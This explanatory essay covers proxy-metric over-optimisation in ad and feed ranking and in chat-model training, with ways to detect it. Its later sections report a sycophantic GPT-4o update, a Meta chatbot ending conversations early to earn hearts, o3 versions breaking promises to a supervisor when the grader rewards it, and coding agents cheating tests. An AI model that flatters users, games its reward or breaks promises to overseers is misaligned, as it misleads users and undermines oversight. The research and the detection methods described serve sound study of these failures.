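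### How many adverts Google should show

Showing more adverts on a results page can raise revenue immediately, but people who keep seeing poor adverts learn to ignore them. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google's researchers measured this effect, which they call ads blindness.

They found that people's willingness to click approaches a new level along a roughly exponential curve. Suppose Google shows 20% more adverts, people eventually become 25% less likely to click on each one, and half of that change happens in the first eight weeks. With these invented figures, and a constant price per click, revenue changes as follows:

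| Weeks after the change | Clicks per advert | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | +20% |
| 2 | −4% | +15% |
| 8 | −12.5% | +5% |
| 24 | −22% | −6% |
| Eventually | −25% | −10% |

Revenue stays above its old level for about 13 weeks. A typical A/B test would therefore end while the extra adverts still looked profitable.

Hohnhold and colleagues measured the learned effect by showing both groups the same adverts for a period after the test. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what they had learned during the test. Running the test for longer isn't enough, because the immediate effect of the adverts is usually much larger than the learned effect and varies with the season and other changes to the system.

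This method gives no results until the test is over, which can take months. They therefore also gave the new version to a different random set of people each day. Each day's set saw the same version as the long-term test group, which had been seeing it for weeks. If that day's set clicked on ten adverts in every hundred and the long-term group on nine, the long-term group had become 10% less willing to click.

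The main cause of blindness to adverts was the quality of the adverts that people had already seen or clicked on. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold et al., 2015) measured quality by the advert's relevance and how good the page behind it was. It also presented a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term metrics, which Google used to create a new criterion for judging changes. In 2011 Google changed the formula that ranks adverts in its auction to give more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking. It later cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say benefited both users and the business.

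They give no revenue figures for the reduction. They also had few data points, because each came from a study that usually lasted about three months, and their model didn't cover changes to the page's design. But the finding that quality predicts blindness makes it less likely that the measured effects came from a flaw in the experiments.

Short-term revenue correctly measured what people did that week, but it left out the later damage that even a small increase in adverts could cause. Google therefore needed to add a term for how users would respond in future. Optimising the old metric less strongly would have reduced the damage but not prevented it.

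### Revenue-only rewards at Pinterest

Pinterest tested a training reward that left out users altogether. Its advert system ranks adverts by expected revenue plus a weighted sum of predicted user actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained to choose those weights, and the minimum revenue an advert must bring, separately for each request. Like the system for Pinterest's main feed, the policy learned from requests with random settings, which here made up at most 0.5% of traffic.

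They then changed the reward and ran more A/B tests. These are the results for the affected traffic, relative to weights that staff had tuned by hand. A click counts as long if the user then stays on the advertiser's page for more than 30 seconds, and a conversion is an action such as a purchase.

| Reward | Revenue | Click rate | Long-click rate | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and user value, weighted by type of campaign | −0.16% | +9.71% | +7.73% | +1.26% |
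| Revenue only | +0.23% | −0.74% | −3.81% | −6.29% |
| Revenue, clicks and long clicks, same weights for all campaigns | −1.29% | +11.0% | +11.4% | −1.05% |

The revenue-only reward raised revenue by 0.23%, but long clicks and conversions fell by far more. Yang and colleagues don't report whether that gain was statistically significant, so it may be noise. The 0.16% fall in revenue under the first reward was not statistically significant. They consider even a 0.5% increase in the click rate substantial, so the first reward looks like a very good trade.

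The tests also show that clicks are an imperfect proxy for purchases. In campaigns where advertisers wanted conversions, a reward that included clicks raised the click rate by 10.11% but lowered the conversion rate by 1.09%. When Yang and colleagues removed the click terms and rewarded conversions alongside revenue, clicks still rose by 8.28%, and conversions rose by 0.28%. The changes in conversions are small, but they are in the direction we would expect if the first policy had favoured adverts that people click on without buying anything.

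The revenue-only policy failed because of what its designers omitted. Nothing in the results suggests that it helped users at first and harmed them only after further training. None of these policies could learn to avoid ads blindness, because they all consider only the immediate reward. Yang and colleagues leave long-term rewards to future work.

### Likes at Spotify

A metric can be a good proxy until teams start designing features to raise it. Schultzberg, a data scientist at Spotify, uses the app's liked songs as an example in *When Proxy Metrics Break* (a post updated in May 2026). Someone who likes a song probably intends to hear it again, so likes can predict retention. A team could get more likes by making the button bigger or animating it, but that wouldn't help anyone discover better music.

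Schultzberg has seen teams raise a proxy by 20% and later find that the north-star metric had barely moved, which matches causal Goodhart. He doesn't identify the experiments or give their sizes, so this is an experienced practitioner's account that others can't check. It is still useful because this kind of loss is easy to miss. Users may be no worse off, even though the team has spent weeks on changes that achieved little.

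He adds that too many likes might do harm, for example if people return to a library full of songs they don't love. That would be over-optimisation in the strict sense, but he offers it as a possibility, not something Spotify observed.

### Facebook's interaction weights

In 2017, people were commenting, liking and sharing less on Facebook, and its teams never worked out exactly why. In January 2018, *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) announced that the News Feed would prioritise posts that start conversations between people. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said these conversations would be better for users' well-being than passively watching videos, though he expected people to spend less time on the site. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found from internal documents that Facebook also made the change because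 staff worried that people might eventually leave if engagement kept falling.

Facebook named its new metric "meaningful social interactions". Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the weights that an internal note set for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

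Hagey and Horwitz report slightly different point values for events. A comment was significant if it had at least five tokens, which are roughly words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that depended on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

A long comment from a stranger was therefore worth 30 × 0.3 = 9 points. If 20 strangers each left an insult of five words or more, the post earned 180 points, the same as from 180 likes by friends, assuming friends' likes counted in full. The weights depended on who commented and how much they wrote, but not on whether the comment was kind.

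#### Where the weights came from

Facebook chose the weights in just over a month. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful. Respondents cared more about who interacted with them than how, and many placed little value on having their posts reshared. Facebook also ran experiments that gave some posts a few more likes or comments, then used the results to predict how many more posts people would write in response.

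The weights therefore partly reflected what would get people to post more, which benefited Facebook but isn't the same as well-being. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society told Metz that the research seemed quite limited, because the note didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that substantial research had led to the metric, and that the company had tested it at three strengths before launch.

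#### What moved

The change worked at first by Facebook's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. The accounts disagree about its effect on time spent. Hagey and Horwitz write that people spent less time on the platform, as Facebook had predicted, but a 2019 note quoted by Metz lists time spent in the News Feed among the metrics that improved.

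The results also varied by country. In April 2018, Facebook found that the metric was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September the company was giving more weight to video in 11 countries. In early 2019, its ranking team concluded that optimising for these interactions no longer helped increase sessions.

Many users had already said in surveys during the summer of 2018 that the quality of their feeds had fallen. That November, a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and then found the same pattern for 13 other popular publishers and sites. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, had complained that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. His example was a post about things white people say, which received 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race.

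Political parties said they had adapted too. One Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change, and Spanish parties told Facebook that harsh attacks got the most engagement. This is an adversarial Goodhart effect, which tests before launch tend to miss.

Some of this evidence is weak. BuzzFeed's traffic from all sources fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, so Peretti had a reason to blame the new ranking. The parties were explaining their own behaviour and may have preferred to blame an algorithm. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period followed clashes over Catalan independence, which could easily account for the increase.

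Some of the change was good. Posts from close friends and family were more trustworthy than those from distant acquaintances, and people found them more meaningful. The harm came mainly from rewarding comments and reshares on public posts. This suggests the metric was a decent proxy for conversations between friends but a poor one for news and politics.

#### The angry emoji

Facebook's weight on angry reactions had a more basic fault. Zuckerberg once encouraged people to use the angry emoji to show that they disliked something, but the ranking formula treated it as a reason to show them more of the same. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, trace how the weights changed relative to a like:

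| Date | Angry | Love |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first change | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Around September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

By 2019, Facebook's data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Later research found that people consistently disliked receiving angry reactions. A proposal that year to give emojis different weights failed because some staff didn't want Facebook to judge between emotions. Metz reports that when Facebook later revised the weights, the team asked communications staff whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

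After Facebook cut the angry emoji's weight to zero, people saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook didn't change. On those measures, the new weights dominated the old ones. But the change to the emoji may not explain all of the improvement, because at about the same time Facebook changed other weights and stopped counting one-character comments, which had carried 15 times the weight of a like.

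Two publications objected to the emphasis on anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* pointed out that all five new emojis had received the higher weight. Reason (2021) added that people clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times, and argued that love therefore influenced the feed far more. These points fairly correct the idea that Facebook set out to reward anger, but the totals don't show which posts benefited. A post with 1,000 angry reactions earned the same 5,000 points however many "love" reactions other posts received.

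The meaning of an emoji also varied by country. In Myanmar, people took a "haha" on a serious post as an insult, but in December 2019 Facebook still gave "haha" the same weight as the other reactions.

#### Why it was hard to fix

Facebook's formula also rewarded posts that Facebook predicted people would share and comment on further down a chain of reshares. Facebook weakened this part of the formula for political and health posts in the spring of 2020, after early tests showed that doing so reduced the spread of false content. An internal Facebook document proposed removing it for all posts, partly because the software that identified political posts missed many of them in countries at risk of violence.

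Zuckerberg was willing to test a wider change. But according to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team proposing it, he wouldn't launch it if there was a "material tradeoff" with meaningful social interactions, the metric it was meant to correct. That metric counted comments and reshares, so a change meant to discourage some of them would usually lower it, even if everyone benefited.

Penalties could also fail because scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but some reached a billion. Facebook sometimes halved the score of a post it judged harmful. Halving a score of a billion still left the post at the top of the feed, and it would have taken about 21 halvings to bring the score down to a few hundred. Live video could be weighted at up to 600 times the normal value, which had helped several poor videos spread extremely quickly. Facebook capped the multiplier at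 60 after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021.

Ranking may have contributed to the decline that the new metric was meant to reverse. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes a 2018 presentation in which an employee argued that a good feed removes the downside of adding friends you barely know, because you rarely see their posts. The employee argued that people then have larger, less personal audiences and share less about themselves. Colleagues disagreed in the comments, and the employee acknowledged that people use Facebook less when ranking is turned off.

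#### The company's reply

Facebook denied that the ranking change had caused the world's divisions. Its spokesman Andy Stone said some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, accused Hagey and Horwitz's newspaper of "deliberate mischaracterizations" of the company's motives. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had a team to deal with this. In August 2021, Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects, the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

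Stone's point is reasonable, but it applies to a broader claim than the best evidence supports. Facebook's tests suggest that particular weights spread more false and unpleasant content than other weights would have. We can't tell from them how much the ranking changed politics. The failure also had more than one cause. The angry emoji's weight had the wrong sign from the start, while comments became a worse measure as publishers and parties learned what the formula rewarded.

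### Twitter's timeline

In an audit of Twitter published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, Milli and colleagues asked users about posts from both their normal timeline, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement, and a timeline in reverse chronological order. Having the same people judge posts from both timelines makes it easier to isolate the effect of the ranking.

The engagement ranking showed more emotionally charged posts and more hostility towards the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. They also didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm chose for them, so their clicks and replies were a poor guide to what they said they wanted, at least for politics. Milli and colleagues then tried ranking posts by users' stated preferences. This reduced anger and hostility but may also have favoured posts that agreed with the user's own side, so stated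 preferences are an imperfect proxy too.

The audit compared two whole timelines, so we can't tell from it which weights were responsible. The weight on replies is an obvious candidate. The *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a guide to an earlier version of the ranking formula, lists 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author engages with. A reply counted 27 times as much as a like, compared with ten times as much in the weights that X published in August 2026. Without a test that changes only the reply weight, we don't know whether this reduction made the feed less hostile.

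## What happened when chat models were trained on combined rewards

A chat model has many more ways to raise its reward than a feed does, because it writes its own replies instead of choosing among posts that people have already written. The training is otherwise similar, with the prompt as the situation, the reply as the action, and the chat model as the policy.

A company first trains the model to predict text, then on examples of good replies. After that comes reinforcement learning: the model writes replies to a prompt, a reward scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. People can't score millions of replies, so the scores usually come from reward models, which are separate models trained to predict people's judgements. When those judgements are choices between two replies, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A combined reward might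 be

reward = w₁·helpfulness + w₂·safety + w₃·user reaction − β·KL

where a different reward model predicts each of the first three terms. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current chat model and the one that training started from, so the last term discourages large changes in behaviour.

Here too, the weights set how much of one reward can be traded for another. With too little weight on safety, the model will help with dangerous requests, and with too much, it will refuse harmless ones. However, a feed's metrics count things that people did, whereas most terms in a chat model's reward are predictions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, warns that the scores from even an almost perfectly trained reward model are at best correlated with how well the chat model performs. Chat models have learned to write long, confident replies that score well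 without being more helpful, and to repeat rare words because of a quirk in the reward model.

### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

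The ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

Adding a new term can change which reply scores highest, even if the old weights stay the same. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.3 on predicted ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. The frank reply scores higher on the primary reward alone, but if the company adds the ratings with a weight of 0.5, the flattering reply has the higher total, 1.00 to 0.95. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published its real weights.

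The update generally did well in offline evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Users in a small A/B test also seemed to like the new model. OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other metrics, and those ratings had just been added to the model's reward. Flattery that raised the reward in training could therefore also improve the test result.

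Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the positive numbers and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery. The rollback to the previous version began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

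An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, which had made replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". The evidence doesn't isolate the ratings as the cause, though the explanation is plausible. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI had seen cases of memory making the flattery worse. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no results for the individual changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so testing them one at a time would not have been enough to catch the problem.

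### Meta's "love" reward

Meta has published much more detail about a similar reward. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of a chat model that differed only in how much weight training gave to "love", a heart reaction that users of Meta's chatbot can add to a reply. Only about one reply in a thousand gets one.

They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to stay. If a user's ratio of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for the same increase in thumbs-up ratings. The analysis controlled for how many prompts people sent on their first day. But it compared different users, so liking the chatbot could explain both the hearts and the return visits.

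The effect may also be small. If the ratio counts hearts among all replies, raising it by 28%, from 0.1% to 0.128%, would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%, even if the whole relationship were causal.

#### Training the reward model

The reward model was trained on a million conversations, 100,000 of which had a heart. Given one new reply that received a heart and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly about 85% of the time. Han and colleagues also used it to score ten earlier chat models on the same 10,000 prompts. The models' average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had measured in A/B tests.

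This is a strong result for an offline test, but none of those ten models had been trained directly to earn hearts. The reward model was also known to be poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals because people rarely give a refusal a heart. Meta left safety to the separate safety reward.

#### Three weights

Each version started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on love was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta used separate prompts for each of the three rewards, so no reply received all three scores. The weights instead set how much each task counted in training. One training run took 256 high-end processors one to two days, so testing many closely spaced weights would take a lot of computing time.

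| Weight on love | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | False refusals | Hearts in A/B test | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% | +28% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose with the weight, as the reward model had predicted. The 95% intervals for the two increases are about 1% to 19% and 19% to 37%. These are probably too narrow, because they treat every prompt as independent even though one person can send many of them.

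Helpfulness fell at the same time, by 0.07 points for the first 0.1 of weight and by another 0.18 for the next 0.2. Han and colleagues describe the two versions' losses as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because a reward model's score has no natural zero. Both versions trained on love also broke safety rules more often than the baseline. No version dominates another on these metrics, so someone still had to choose between them. Han and colleagues thought the weight of 0.1 struck a healthy balance.

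#### Saying goodbye too often

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. At the highest weight, the chat model began to end conversations that users hadn't finished. When people typed something unclear, it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on love also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

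This resembles the causal Goodhart effect, since adding a farewell doesn't make a conversation good.

Farewells accounted for only part of the increase in hearts. Replies also became more cheerful, and the largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Reply length hardly changed, so the increase did not come from longer replies, a common way of inflating a reward.

The number of real hearts was still rising at the highest weight, so the reward model still predicted them. But hearts had become a worse measure of whether the chatbot was useful, and better predictions of hearts would not have fixed that. Meta didn't report retention from the A/B test, so we don't know whether retention rose along with hearts.

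### The over-optimisation curve

Three weights are too few to show where more optimisation begins to do harm. Measuring the whole curve with human judges would require a huge number of ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a model:

1. Take a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treat its "gold" score as the truth.
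2. Use it to pick the better reply in each of 100,000 pairs.
3. Train smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of these choices, keeping the rest for checking.
4. Optimise a chat model against one proxy while recording both scores.

They optimised the proxy score using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the chat model writes n replies and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

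To describe the curves, they measured how far the optimised policy had moved from the original by d = √KL. For best-of-n sampling, KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The increase in the gold score is then

best-of-n: d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β·ln d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. A larger α means a steeper rise, and a larger β means that the curve turns down sooner. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n sampling and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The second formula doesn't hold very close to the start, where its slope would be infinite.

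With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n sampling gives

| Replies to choose from | d | Increase in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Choosing from 22,000 replies is therefore no better than choosing from six, and takes thousands of times as much computation. The table also shows why mild over-optimisation can be hard to notice, since the curve is flat near its peak even as the number of replies changes enormously.

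Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. This makes the formula more convincing than one fitted to all the data afterwards.

#### What moves the peak

Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so it took more optimisation to do harm. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing.

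A larger chat model did not over-optimise sooner. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same distance from their starting points. The larger one gained less because it was better to begin with. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, so this is weak evidence about today's much larger models.

Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original policy than best-of-n sampling did for the same improvement. The distance d therefore can't be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods, and a safe value of d for one method is a poor guide to a safe value for the other. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score.

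They interpret α as reflecting regressional error and attribute most of the later fall to extremal effects. For example, longer answers may be better within the range the proxy learned from, but selecting for length eventually produces far more text than people want.

Some methods train the chat model directly on pairs of replies, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with GPT-4's choices between replies in place of the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. Over-optimisation therefore still happens without a separate reward model, because the training data is only a sample of people's preferences.

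### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a neat formula for the effect of more comparisons. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one by treating training as choosing the best from many random options.

Suppose the true values of possible replies follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N replies is then about σ√(2 ln N) above the average when N is large. Two things limit how large N can effectively be:

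- If the policy may have a divergence of at most K from the original, its average gain can't exceed σ√(2K). This is roughly what it would get by choosing the best of e^K replies.
- M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies. The data reveals nothing about the others, so choosing one of those is no better than guessing.

Only some of the compared replies will be relevant to a new prompt. If that fraction is p, the two limits combine to give

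gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min[K, ln(1 + 2pM)])

Aouad and colleagues also construct a method that comes within a constant factor of this limit. The formula implies that K should grow roughly in line with ln(pM). A much smaller K wastes some of the company's data, and a much larger one risks over-optimisation.

Collecting more comparisons raises the possible gain very little. If p is 1 and we ignore the small constants, a thousand comparisons support a divergence of about 6.9, and a million support about 13.8. Doubling the divergence raises the possible gain by only about 41%. To double the possible gain, a company would have to go from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

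They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found the peak gold score for each amount of data and checked how that peak grew with M. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

Gains clearly grow very slowly with data, but the evidence that they follow √ln M is weaker than it appears from those figures. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, and for the smallest proxy the difference between the two fits was not statistically significant. With the larger proxies and consistent labels, √ln M fit significantly better, and its fit remained good when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

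The new formula supplements the older curves. It describes how high the gold score can peak, but not how quickly it falls afterwards. Its derivation assumes normal distributions, but the real gold scores were somewhat skewed. Aouad and colleagues optimised by selecting or reweighting replies that an unchanged chat model had already written. They leave tests with human preferences and full policy training to future work.

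### Several rewards, several peaks

One component of a combined reward can pass its useful range while another still has room to improve. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* by training GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of a conversation. One reward measured how closely the model's wording matched the line a person had written. The other measured whether the two lines had the same purpose, such as asking a question.

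The researchers first trained chat models on each reward separately. Both times, an independent evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the reward value at which the score starts to fall that reward's proxy point. They used results from all the runs to estimate the best combination of reward values, which differed from the two proxy points found separately. They attribute the difference to the correlation between the rewards.

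Here is an invented example of how correlation can have this effect. The two rewards, a and b, both start at zero, and the value to users is 6(a + b) − (a + b)². This value peaks at 9, when a + b = 3.

| | Best a when training on a alone | Value if a and b both reach their separate best |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a leaves b unchanged | 3 | 0 |
| Raising a by 1 also raises b by 0.5 | 2 | 8 |

In the second row, training on a alone also raises b, so the total reaches 3 when a is only 2. If the company trains on both equally, each should stop at 1.5. In both rows, the limits found by training on a and b separately are too high for training on them together.

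How well a set of fixed weights works also depends on how long training lasts. The weights may work well in a short run, but in a longer one the component that rises fastest will pass its best value, or proxy point, first. Stopping the run then keeps that component from rising further but gives up further gains in the others. Moskovitz and colleagues instead let the weights change during training to keep each reward near its proxy point.

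The experiment is a useful demonstration, but it covers one small model, one dataset and two rewards. The best combination was estimated from the peak of a surface fitted to the results, and no single run reached that peak.

### A model in place of the truth

The main weakness of all these curves is that people did not judge whether the replies got worse. Gao's gold score came from a reward model, as did Aouad's, and the study of direct training used GPT-4. Moskovitz and colleagues averaged several automatic measures of text quality and variety.

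This method doesn't detect mistakes in the gold model, which substitutes for human judgement. If the gold model gives high scores to flattery, a chat model can become more flattering while both its proxy and gold scores rise, and the experiment will record an improvement. The GPT-4o update could have looked like a success by this measure. Gao and colleagues describe leaving out this source of over-optimisation as the main limitation of their work.

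Human ratings wouldn't remove the problem completely, because people also choose replies that only appear to be what they want. In an earlier experiment, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball.

Using a gold model in place of human judges may also make proxies look safer than they are. The gold and proxy models in Gao's experiments had the same basic design, so they may have made some of the same mistakes, such as giving high scores to replies that a person would object to. The random errors that Aouad and colleagues added to their labels don't test for shared mistakes, because random errors tend to cancel out in a large dataset, while a shared bias toward flattery or length does not.

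The general shape of the curves is still credible, since it appeared with different models, training methods and substitutes for the true goal. But a company can't use the curves to work out how much optimisation is right for its own product. The results from Meta and OpenAI, by contrast, involve real users, but Meta's cover only three weights and OpenAI's only a single update, and neither company could measure the goal itself.

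### Learning what the grader rewards

Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward deliberately. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether later models had begun to act on their beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores replies during training. They took four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents in which the grader rewarded one behaviour while users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either break the promise or leave a coding task unfinished. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing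 the task and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, but 9% when those preferences were reversed. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions also sided more with the grader on harmless choices of coding style. The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the conclusion depends on the documents having changed only the intended beliefs. If the pattern is general, a high reward will be weaker evidence that a model behaves well when it doesn't expect to be graded.

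## Detecting over-optimisation and limiting it

To detect over-optimisation, a team has to compare the reward with a measure that plays no part in training, because the reward keeps rising after performance on the actual goal has started to fall. The team also needs to take that measurement before training starts so that it can tell what has changed.

### A measure kept out of training

For a consumer product, this measure might be a survey, an expert review of a sample of the system's decisions, or retention several weeks later. These are too slow or expensive to score every decision, but a team can check them occasionally.

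Developers of chat models often use a stronger model for the check. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions. A cheap judge model marked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Every 20 training steps, the cheap judge and a stronger one, which cost 20 times as much to run, graded answers to questions from a separate benchmark. Both scores rose until around step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall. The cheap judge's score kept rising, to 72%. When the researchers repeated this with science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

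Yang and colleagues treat one judge's score rising while the other's falls as the warning sign of over-optimisation. A gap between the scores is weak evidence by itself, because one judge may be stricter, but a fixed difference in strictness can't make the scores move in opposite directions. Opposite movement isn't conclusive, because the stronger judge's errors might change as the answers change, so they also looked at the answers, which had become more alike and more like templates.

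A simple rule is to pause training when the held-out score falls three times in a row while the reward rises, then go back to the best saved version. If the true score were flat and the noise in each reading independent, any four consecutive readings would be in descending order one time in 24. A long run contains many sets of four readings, which makes a false alarm more likely, so the total fall should also exceed the margin of error.

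For code, the check can be a set of tests hidden from the model. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for cheating by coding agents, found only three cases on unambiguous problems in which cheating code passed all the visible and hidden tests.

A check for over-optimisation needs to be tested on fresh data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that developers tuned until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on a small set of cases. On the full set, it agreed 51.9% of the time. In early runs of the same project, agents could read saved results from previous evaluations, so a team should store its held-out answers where the system can't reach them.

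### Holding users back from every launch

A cumulative holdback compares the current product with the version before a series of launches. Zito and colleagues call it the best tool they have found for validating a proxy, provided it covers all the launches made based on that proxy.

Adding up the results of separate A/B tests is no substitute for a holdback. Spotify's *What is a Cumulative Holdback Evaluation?* explains that one feature may cancel part of another's effect, or capture the same users' attention. The winner's curse also inflates the total. According to GrowthBook, which sells experimentation software, Airbnb's summed test results were twice the gain measured in a holdback, and still 1.3 times as large after a correction for bias. Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?* reports that some changes that did well individually had a negative combined effect over several months.

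Holdbacks also reveal effects that slowly reverse. Sigerson and colleagues describe a group of Facebook users whose feeds had fewer penalties for low-quality content, such as clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most metrics, but after two years they were less active. At YouTube, ranking "trashy" videos lower reduced watch time by 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months watch time had risen above that of a holdout group.

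To use a holdback as a test of the proxy, a team can add up the gains in the north star that the proxy predicted for each launch and compare the total with the measured difference:

- If the margin of error includes the predicted total, continue.
- If the measured gain is positive but clearly smaller than predicted, refit the proxy.
- If the measured effect is clearly negative, stop launching on the proxy and retest the largest launches separately.

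The retests are necessary because the holdback gives one number for the whole series. Sigerson and colleagues say that separating the effects of individual refinements is an open problem.

A holdback typically contains 1% to 5% of users, according to Spotify. These users miss improvements, so companies usually exempt bug fixes and replace the group from time to time. The comparison also weakens if held-back users encounter the changes indirectly, such as through friends who have the new features. An easier option is to launch a single change to 90% of users and keep the rest on the old version for several weeks. Schultzberg says Spotify often does this to measure retention at, for example, six weeks.

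### Tracking the correlation

A holdback shows that the proxy has failed but may take months to do so. A team can also track the correlation between proxy and goal over a moving window:

gₜ = corr(proxy, goal) over the last W observations

*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) tested this on a model trained to answer yes-or-no legal questions. The reward counted citations, legal jargon and length, and ignored whether the answer was right. The reward rose steadily, while the correlation stayed close to zero and ended at −0.02. The low correlation correctly showed that the reward was bad, but it had been low from early on, so this wasn't a case of a good proxy breaking down.

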